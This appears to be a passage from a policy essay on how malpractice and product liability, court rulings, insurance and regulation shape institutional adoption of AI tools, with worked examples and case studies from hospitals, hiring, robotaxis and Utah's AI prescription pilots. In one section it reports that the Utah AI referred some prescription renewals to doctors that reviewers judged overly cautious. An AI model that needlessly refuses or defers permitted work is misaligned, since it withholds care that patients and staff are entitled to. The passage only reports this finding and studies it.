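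The tool's errors might lead to claims more often than staff errors do, because the institution has departed from customary practice. When staff follow custom, an expert witness can testify that most of their colleagues would have done the same, so few lawyers will expect to win the case and take it. The first institution to use a new tool doesn't have that defence. The tool may also keep a record of every recommendation, which makes its errors easier to prove. If it makes the same mistake many times, one lawyer can bring all the claims together.

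The incentive reverses once using the tool becomes the standard of care, because an expert can then testify that a careful institution would have used it. If the two claim rates swap, for example, the institution pays 15 claims without the tool and 4 with it.

Suppose also that the rates shift steadily between these two situations as more institutions adopt the tool. If s is the share that use it, the number of claims is

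with the tool: 200 × (0.05 − 0.03s) = 10 − 6s

without the tool: 300 × (0.02 + 0.03s) = 6 + 9s.

Waiting and adopting lead to equally many claims when s is about 27%. Below that share, an institution pays fewer claims if it waits for others to go first, and above it, fewer if it adopts. Liability could therefore slow early adoption and speed up later adoption.

Courts sometimes require a precaution before it becomes customary. In the American case *T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. Courts have usually been more reluctant to overrule medical custom, but Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argued in *When AIs Outperform Physicians* (2019) that malpractice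 law could one day require doctors to use AI that outperforms them, and that doctors might then rely on it too heavily.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) examines how American malpractice law would treat a doctor who accepts or rejects an AI system's advice. According to HealthExec's summary, the two riskiest choices are rejecting a recommendation of standard care and accepting a recommendation of unusual care. In both cases the doctor departs from customary practice and may be liable if the patient is harmed. MedTech Dive notes that this gives doctors a reason to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, even where the AI could outperform them. Price and colleagues expected that doctors would first be able to cite AI advice in defence of unusual care, and that courts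 would hold them liable for ignoring it only much later.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested how potential jurors judge doctors who accept or reject advice from an AI system. A representative sample of American adults each read one of four versions of a scenario in which a doctor treats ovarian cancer. The system recommended either the standard dose of a drug or five times as much, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

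Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany in 2023 and 2024 (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They included German doctors because German courts appoint medical experts whose opinion often decides the case, whereas American juries weigh the testimony of experts hired by each side.

| Average rating | Standard dose advised, doctor accepts | Standard dose advised, doctor rejects | High dose advised, doctor accepts | High dose advised, doctor rejects |
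|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |

(The published average for German doctors who read about an accepted high dose is 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

Doctors who rejected standard advice got the lowest average rating in every group. But when the system recommended the high dose, doctors gained no protection by overriding it and giving the usual dose. This contradicts the prediction that malpractice law will push doctors to ignore unusual advice. Among American adults, the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71 between the two experiments, though the wording of the question also changed.

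Both experiments describe a hospital where the AI system is already routine, so they are evidence about the later stages of adoption and reveal little about the legal risk to the first hospital that installs such a system. They also can't show whether a doctor would face less legal risk with no AI at all.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Participants sided with the patient 56% of the time when the story mentioned no AI, and 50% of the time when an AI had missed the bleed too. When the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had overruled it, nearly 75% sided with the patient. In the version where both had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's all-clear was wrong reduced support for the patient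 from 50% to a third.

A radiologist could still lose fewer cases with the tool than without it. Suppose radiologists working alone miss 100 bleeds, every patient sues, and juries decide as in the experiment. The patients would then win 56 cases. If a tool flags 60 of those bleeds and the radiologists act on 50 of the flags, only 50 patients sue, and about 28 win. The radiologists would have to ignore 48 of the 60 correct flags to lose as many cases as they did without the tool. The penalty for overruling a correct flag is therefore a weak reason to avoid the tool but a strong reason to follow its flags, even wrong ones. Extra scans after false alarms then take patients' time and money.

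A hospital can reduce the penalty by changing how its radiologists work. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up with 282 mock jurors, again about a bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in their duty. When the radiologist had also read the scan beforehand, 53% did. But the extra reading takes some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

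All these participants judged short written stories without hearing witnesses or debating with other jurors. Most real malpractice claims also settle before trial, although settlements depend partly on what the parties expect a jury to decide.

### What courts have decided so far

Few courts have ruled on injuries caused by modern AI. The best-known cases concern bad information and lost opportunities, and several depend on whether an organisation can avoid liability by blaming its software.

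In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares. The chatbot wrongly answered that passengers could apply for the reduction after travelling on a full-price ticket. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It treated the chatbot as part of the website and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

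The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada had offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked. A company that could show careful testing might do better. But the tribunal applied ordinary negligence rules without difficulty, and the company that used the chatbot had to pay.

*Mobley v. Workday* could make the seller of the software liable too. Derek Mobley sued in 2023 because employers that used Workday's recruitment software had rejected him 80 to 100 times, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. He alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In June 2026, she also allowed claims under California law, even for applicants outside the state, because the software allegedly scored them in California, according to Duane Morris's *The Class Action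 Weekly Wire*.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to split up this group and to reject a class action that could cover millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the hearing is on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates. Workday argues that employers made every hiring decision themselves. If it wins that argument, its customers will have to defend their use of the software's rankings, although they know much less than Workday about how the software produces them.

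Such lawsuits are still rare. Experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* suggest that many applicants don't know employers use AI. In the invented example, a tool's errors led to more claims than staff errors did. But a tool's errors can also lead to fewer claims if people never find out that the tool affected them. The institution then has too little reason to make the tool safe.

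Judges have been clearest with lawyers who cite invented cases. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a federal judge in New York found that 14 of the 60 cases in a brief didn't exist. The lawyer filed more false citations after she had warned him, so in February 2026 she entered judgment against his client without a trial. In October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) notes that she objected to lawyers refusing to check the results of AI research, not to their using AI for it.

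These penalties haven't stopped careless use. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* counts 574 American court cases involving AI errors in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025. Recorded fines total just over $1.15 million, or about $1,000 per case across the 1,100 cases. In 60% of the cases, the person was representing themselves and so couldn't be punished by losing a law licence.

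### The law in Europe and the United States

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems and cloud services, as a product. A company that provides an AI system counts as its manufacturer and can be liable without being at fault, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). A manufacturer can also be liable for defects caused by a later update, or by its failure to supply a necessary safety update.

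The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A patient can't normally inspect a company's model or test results, but once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose the relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. *Defective By Design* (Cutajar, 2026) explains that claims over complex technology often failed under the old rules because manufacturers knew far more than the people they had injured.

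Only individuals can claim under these rules, and only for certain kinds of harm, such as physical injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that the directive now expressly includes medically recognised psychological harm. The directive would cover the patient with the missed bleed, but not Moffatt's airfare or Mobley's rejected applications. A hospital can't use it to recover its own financial losses.

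According to Mondaq's *Who's Liable Now?*, a business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as a manufacturer. A hospital that retrained a diagnostic tool on its own patients' data might therefore make the tool more accurate but also take on the manufacturer's liability. The hospital would face less legal risk if the vendor did the retraining or approved it.

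Many countries were slow to write the directive into national law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* found in June 2026 that only Hungary had adopted legislation, and that other countries' drafts differed in potentially important ways. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although its government said it would meet the deadline. Someone injured in a country that misses the deadline generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company.

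The EU had also planned an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that someone's fault had caused the harm. The European Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*), so each country's own law still governs negligence claims over AI. In Britain, the Law Commission has proposed treating software as a product as well, but its consultation runs until January 2027.

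Liability in the United States depends mainly on state law, but two federal bills from 2025 would change AI developers' liability in opposite directions. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley's AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools, if the developers publish certain information about their models.

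Some states don't let defendants shift the blame to AI. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. Connecticut's SB 5, in force since October, stops employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). Employers there can still use AI, but they will want proof that it doesn't discriminate.

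### Contracts and insurance

Contracts can move a loss from one company to another after the injured person has been paid. Software sellers usually cap what they owe a customer, often at one year's fees. Suppose a hospital pays $200,000 a year for a tool and has to pay a patient $2 million because of the tool's error. Under such a cap, the hospital can recover at most $200,000 from the seller and must bear the rest. The cap also gives the seller less reason to prevent expensive errors, because it owes the hospital no more than $200,000 however large the loss.

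A hospital can ask an AI vendor for an indemnity, which is a promise to cover specified claims by other people. Since 2023, Microsoft has promised to defend business customers whom copyright owners sue over the output of its Copilot tools. Such promises usually don't cover wrong diagnoses or unlawful hiring decisions, which worry hospitals and employers more. A large hospital group may be able to negotiate better terms, but a small clinic often has to accept the standard contract. In the EU, no contract can take away an injured person's rights under the Product Liability Directive.

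Insurance could cover the remaining $1.8 million, but some insurers have begun to exclude AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to use such exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for insurance policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A hospital whose policy contains such an exclusion would have to pay for the tool's errors itself, though the policy would still cover errors by its staff.

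Insurers worry about AI partly because the same error can affect many customers at once. If 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance of a large claim in a given year, and the claims are independent, an insurer can expect about ten a year and will rarely see more than 20. If all 1,000 hospitals use the same model and a faulty update causes the claims, the insurer may see none for 99 years and 1,000 in the next. The average is the same, but the insurer needs much more capital to survive the bad year.

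Other insurers see a new market. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 a company called Armilla began selling cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla tests a model first, and the policy can pay out if the model's performance later falls below an agreed level. The test adds another review before a hospital can use a tool, but the insurance replaces an unknown risk with a yearly premium that the hospital can compare with the tool's benefits.

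### Does liability slow adoption?

Direct evidence is scarce because institutions rarely disclose why they rejected a tool. Surveys of ordinary firms suggest that a lack of obvious uses holds back more of them than legal worries do. Most hospitals were using predictive models by 2023, even though an error there can lead to a large claim, and well before courts had settled who was responsible for the models.

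Fear of lawsuits can also increase the use of technology. Baicker, Fisher and Chandra (2007) compared American states in *Malpractice Liability Costs and the Practice of Medicine in the Medicare Program* and found that Medicare spent about 2% more on imaging where malpractice payments per doctor were 10% higher. Doctors there may have ordered extra scans to protect themselves. Doctors could adopt AI tools that give second opinions for the same reason, whether or not the tools are useful. But new AI tools are not standard care, as scans were, so the finding may not apply to them.

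Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have found that liability has mixed effects on the invention of medical devices. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), they report that medical device patenting fell when American states limited the liability of healthcare providers, probably because providers with less to fear from lawsuits were less willing to pay for devices that prevent injuries. This suggests that protecting hospitals from claims could reduce demand for safer AI.

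*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) describes how liability slowed innovation in medical implants. Around 1990, patients with faulty jaw and breast implants sued the companies that had supplied the raw materials. These suppliers had earned very little from implants, so many stopped selling to implant makers. Patenting of new implants then fell by about a third compared with other medical devices, and the decline extended to implants not involved in the lawsuits. Similarly, a developer that earns a few cents per diagnosis from a general-purpose model might ban medical uses instead of making the model safer if it expected to face claims worth millions.

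Uncertainty about the rules may also deter institutions more than strict rules would. Suppose lawyers think the share of the tool's errors that lead to a paid claim is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, which averages to 5%. The institution would pay $5 million a year on average, but it has to be ready to pay $9 million. If a stricter rule fixed the share at 7%, the institution would pay $7 million. A cautious institution might prefer the stricter rule, even though it costs more on average, because it could budget for a known amount.

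Craswell and Calfee showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) that unclear legal standards can make people either too careful or not careful enough, depending on how a little more care changes their chance of being held liable. It is therefore plausible that unclear law delays institutions' use of AI, but this finding doesn't show that uncertainty has a larger effect than strictness.

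### Comparing the remedies

Reformers have proposed safe harbours, strict liability with insurance, and no-fault compensation. The invented example illustrates how each would change an institution's choice. Suppose that an average error does $50,000 of harm, and that a paid claim still costs $500,000 because usually only the most badly injured people sue. Under strict liability, every injured person receives full compensation. Under no-fault compensation, a fund pays each injured person $20,000 and charges institutions according to their errors.

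| Rule | Yearly cost, staff alone | Yearly cost, with the tool | People paid, with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, as now | $3 million | $5 million | 10 of 200 |
| Safe harbour cuts the tool's claim rate to 1% | $3 million | $1 million | 2 of 200 |
| Strict liability for the tool's errors only | $3 million | $10 million | 200 of 200 |
| Strict liability for all errors | $15 million | $10 million | 200 of 200 |
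| No-fault fund for all errors | $6 million | $4 million | 200 of 200, in part |

A safe harbour protects institutions or developers from some lawsuits if they meet set conditions. It would quickly encourage adoption, but it could also encourage the use of bad tools. If 1% of a tool's errors and 2% of staff errors led to claims, a tool that made 500 errors would lead to five claims, while staff who made 300 would lead to six. The conditions would therefore have to include evidence that the tool performs at least as well as current practice. The RISE Act would require developers to publish information about the model, but that doesn't establish how well the tool performs compared with current practice.

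Strict liability gives sellers a good reason to reduce errors, and compulsory insurance would ensure that they could pay damages. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed this combination for advanced AI, mainly because of the risk of catastrophes. But if staff errors remained under negligence rules, strict liability for AI alone would make the safer tool look even more expensive. It would hardly matter whether the seller or the institution paid, because the seller would add its expected costs to the price. The EU directive has a mild version of this problem, because it covers defective tools but not doctors' mistakes. Its effect should be smaller than in the table, because patients still have to prove a defect or rely on a presumption.

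No-fault compensation pays injured people regardless of who was to blame. The United States has used it for vaccines since 1988, after lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the market. The money comes from a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease the vaccine protects against. A similar scheme for AI would make costs predictable for hospitals and AI companies, but a flat tax would be no higher for a dangerous product than for a safe one. Someone still has to decide whether the vaccine caused the injury, and this would often be harder with diagnostic AI because the patient was already ill.

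New Zealand's accident compensation scheme covers injuries caused by medical treatment, and in return patients generally can't sue for compensation. A hospital there can replace a staff decision with an AI tool without risking more compensation claims for departing from customary practice, because compensation doesn't depend on proving negligence. But unless the hospital's contributions to the scheme rise with the number of injuries, it also saves nothing on compensation by choosing whichever option is safer.

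## Will more capable systems overcome these barriers, and can slow adoption slow progress?

New Zealand lowered one barrier by changing its law on injuries, a change that better AI could not have made by itself. People who expect fast adoption reply that better systems give institutions more reason to change their rules. A hospital would find it harder to turn down a tool that halved its waiting list than one that saved each doctor ten minutes a day.

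### Why capability might win

Much of the work of approving a system is reading and writing, which AI can do. An agent could draft a federal agency's impact assessment, answer a bank's questions about a vendor and connect the new system to old databases. Officials would still have to read the results, but they would no longer wait months for the documents.

Institutions that refuse to change can also lose customers to new firms built around AI, but this takes time. If such firms have 1% of a market and double their sales each year relative to the older firms, they reach half the market in under seven years. If their relative sales grow by 50% a year instead, it takes more than 11 years.

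Governments compete as well. Doctronic, the company behind Utah's prescription trial, approached the state with a proposal and has since talked to regulators in Arizona, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, mentions about 40 new pilot proposals. Companies are unlikely to propose such trials until they think their systems are good enough, so more capable systems create pressure to change the rules.

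### Why it might not

The American College of Physicians (ACP) objects to AI approving renewals independently, without a physician who reviews the decision at the time and is accountable for it. Greater accuracy addresses only part of that objection, because a better model still can't hold or lose a medical licence.

Evidence from real use also takes time to collect. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years, while 3,000 cars would need five months. Permission to run more cars therefore speeds up the collection of evidence, but improving the driving system doesn't, and a major upgrade may mean starting the count again.

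Greater autonomy also makes each approval riskier. Suppose a system makes errors in 3% of 10,000 cases, and a doctor who checks every case catches 90% of the errors. Thirty errors then reach patients. Without the doctor, all 300 would, so the system would have to make one-tenth as many errors to keep the harm the same.

### Software and radiology

Adoption can be fast when almost nobody has to give permission, as in software development, where a programmer can install a coding assistant in minutes. The share of developers using AI tools in Stack Overflow's yearly surveys rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024. People's capacity to review the extra code became the main constraint, and the firm that He and colleagues studied eased it by having software do more of the checking.

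Radiology has moved much more slowly. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. In a September 2025 essay in *Works in Progress*, Deena Mousa reported that the FDA had cleared more than 700 AI tools for radiology, yet American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology positions that year, and radiologists' average pay had risen 48% since 2015, to $520,000.

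Approval to sell the tools was not what limited their use. Most tools look for only a few conditions and assist a radiologist, who still signs the report. Reading images took only 36% of radiologists' time in one study that Mousa cites. Even if AI did all the reading, each radiologist could handle only about 1.6 times as many cases, and doctors may order more scans when results come back faster.

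A Swedish trial reduced the amount of human reading needed in breast screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden, but in the MASAI trial AI selected low-risk mammograms to be read by only one. Lång and colleagues (2023) reported that this cut readings by 44% without reducing the number of cancers found. The trial's main outcome was the rate of cancers that appeared between screenings, which was not reported until January 2026, nearly five years after the trial began. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. A better model could not have produced this result sooner, because the researchers had to wait to see which women developed cancer.

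### Robotaxis

Google began developing self-driving cars in 2009, and the project, which became the company Waymo, opened fully driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. For most of that time the constraint was technical, but permits then became more important. In August 2023 California let Waymo and its rival Cruise charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at all hours. That October, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks and said one reason was that the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors, Cruise's owner, stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

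Waymo kept its permits and grew quickly. Liberal.gr's *Waymo* reports that its paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, doubling about every six and a half months. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the service was open to the public in 14 cities by September. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo expanded by that amount in October, in five areas where it already operated.

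Waymo's safety record helped it expand. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who include Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. This is strong evidence about injuries, but far too few miles to establish whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Federal agencies are investigating how the cars behave around school buses.

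Waymo's 500,000 trips a week are still only about 0.2% of Uber's weekly total, based on the roughly 13.5 billion trips Uber completed worldwide in 2025. Permit requirements still hold back some rivals, including Tesla, which lacked the permits it needed for driverless service in California, according to Liberal.gr. Waymo's next constraint may be the cost of running empty cars, which better driving alone won't fill. In September it completed a record 1,528,823 rides in California, but it now drives nearly half its miles without a passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

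### Utah's prescription trial

In Utah, the constraint was a law that reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, removed it for 12 months. The state's licensing division promised not to enforce certain rules against Doctronic as long as the company renewed only listed drugs and followed agreed safeguards. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the office can't grant such relief alone, so it needed the division's consent. Federal law could also have been an obstacle, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

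The agreement relaxed licensing but left patients' right to sue intact. Doctronic's terms of service, however, stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed deleting the first clause and exempting renewals from the cap. The company had also bought malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

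Doctors check the AI less as it builds a record. The table compares Doctronic's plan with that of Nolla Health, whose AI has prescribed acne creams and gels in Utah since October 2026. The figures come from Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

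| Oversight | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor approves before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews afterwards | Next 1,000 | Next 400 |
| Spot checks | Random sample | At least 10%, monthly |

Accounts of Doctronic's thresholds differ. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the first threshold, 250 cases, applies to each class of drug, which would be a much stricter test. Small samples can miss rare errors. If doctors found no serious mistakes in 250 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases). After 1,250 cases without a serious mistake, that limit would fall to 0.24%.

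In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and either the first doctor or a second one found 97% appropriate. At these rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals out of 1,000 requests, about 22 of which neither doctor would approve without more information. It would pass the other 280 to a doctor, and about 87 of those referrals would be overly cautious, based on the 31% that doctors judged to be so. The sample was small and the reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, though the state has since started an independent review.

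Seven months into Utah's Doctronic trial, a doctor still reviewed every prescription renewal, so relaxing the law had not yet saved doctors much time. The constraint was now a lack of evidence, and keeping the reviews until there is more may be sensible. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* notes that outside testers had found vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. After about three months, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it also had no robust evidence of benefits.

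The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the trial only after the system went live. In April, 11 of its 14 members called for an immediate suspension, arguing that each refill requires a clinical reassessment. The state refused the next day because doctors were still approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). But officials later set up a working group with the board and removed at least one drug from the list. Nolla met the board before its own trial began, and the board chose the physician who oversees the reviews.

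Utah approved three more pilots in October, including Nolla's. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes the other two, which cover prescription refills and physical therapy plans. Utah's pilots went from renewing old prescriptions to choosing new ones in less than a year. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, had warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a system after adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. Nolla, however, needed a separate agreement for its pilot.

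### Can slow adoption starve AI of money?

If institutions take years to adopt AI, developers' revenue could fall short of their plans, and investors could refuse to cover the difference. Training compute would then grow more slowly, and capability probably would too.

The latest revenue figures are unaudited and come from unnamed sources. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Such figures are usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, so they overstate what a fast-growing company earned over the past year.

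OpenAI's spending plans are enormous. In November 2025 Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. CNBC reported in February 2026 that the company had given investors a target of roughly $600 billion for computing through 2030, and expected revenue of more than $280 billion in that year. The plan may have changed since, but it shows how much depends on growth:

| Revenue growth from $70 billion | Revenue in 2030 | Total revenue, 2026–2030 |
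|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | $145 billion | about $500 billion |
| 41% a year | $280 billion | about $760 billion |

Both totals assume that OpenAI earns about $45 billion in 2026. With 41% growth, computing would take nearly 80% of five years' revenue, leaving little for staff and other expenses. With 20% growth, revenue wouldn't cover the computing. But OpenAI's annualised revenue was only a little over $20 billion at the end of 2025, so the plan allows for growth to slow sharply from this year's pace. The growth needed depends heavily on the starting figure, though. A report in August had put that figure at just over $40 billion, from which OpenAI would need to grow 63% a year.

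Anthropic's finances look less stretched for now. Its annualised revenue is well above the nearly $40 billion a year that Epoch AI estimates it spends on compute and infrastructure. Its longer-term commitments include $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, announced in November 2025. If its spending grew fourfold again, to about $160 billion a year, its revenue would have to rise about 2.5-fold in a year to match it.

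Slow adoption by hospitals and courts need not cause a revenue shortfall, because developers can sell to software companies and other customers that need few permissions. If regulated institutions made up a third of the potential market and bought nothing, but sales to everyone else still grew 41% a year, total revenue would reach any given level about 14 months later than it otherwise would. The more serious danger is that ordinary firms also stop increasing their purchases, perhaps because AI still adds nothing to their profits. Disappointing results would then be as much a cause of the shortfall as slow approval, and investors might leave before the regulated institutions decided whether to buy.

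### AI inside AI companies

AI developers can also use their own systems without waiting for any hospital, bank or regulator. OpenAI, for example, can give its researchers a new agent as soon as its own safety rules allow. If such agents speed up AI research enough, AI capabilities could advance much faster than other institutions adopt them.

Internal use still costs money. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work per day at public prices. That rate comes to about $600,000 over 250 working days, though the work costs OpenAI less to provide. No outside customer pays for it directly, so internal use can keep progress going while adoption is slow only as long as sales or investors cover the cost.

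If institutions fall further behind AI companies, later approvals would also become harder. An institution that skipped several generations of AI would have to judge a much more autonomous system with little experience of its predecessors. Its reviewers would have good reason to ask for more evidence, so rapid AI progress could lengthen delays in adoption.

### When is delay worth it?

Some of the delays in these cases probably led to deaths. The Utah AI office cites an estimate of 125,000 American deaths a year linked to people not taking their medication as prescribed. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting prescriptions. Utah has about 1% of the US population, so its share of the deaths linked to that difficulty would be roughly 375 a year. If AI renewals prevented one in ten of those, each year of delay would mean about 37 more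 deaths. But these figures are rough associations, and Pavelle's 30% includes people who can't afford their medicine, whom an easier renewal may not help.

Quick adoption can also do harm. American clinics took up an earlier type of mammography software after Medicare began paying extra for it in 2002. Fenton and colleagues (2007) found that biopsies rose by about 20% at centres that used it, with no clear increase in the cancers detected. In a much larger study, Lehman and colleagues (2015) found no improvement in accuracy. Radiologists could not have predicted from sales claims that the Swedish system would work well and this software would not.

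An invented example shows how long it can be worth waiting for a test. Suppose a tool has an 80% chance of working. In full use, it would save 100 lives a year if it works and cause 50 deaths a year if it doesn't. Suppose also that a proper test always gives the right answer, and that without one nobody would notice the harm.

| Policy | Average lives saved over ten years |
|---|---|
| Adopt everywhere now, without a test | 700 |
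| Test for one year, then adopt if it works | 720 |
| The same, with a tenth of hospitals using it during the test | 727 |
| Test for three years, then adopt if it works | 560 |
| Wait three years for paperwork, then adopt without a test | 490 |

In this example, a test is worth waiting for only if it takes less than 15 months. A tool that is more likely to fail, or does more harm when it fails, justifies a longer wait. Utah's staged trial and Waymo's expansion by area resemble the third policy, because limited use produces the evidence for wider use. The rollout of the Epic sepsis tool was closer to the first policy, because independent testing came late. A two-year wait for a federal contract resembles the last policy if nobody tests the system in the meantime.
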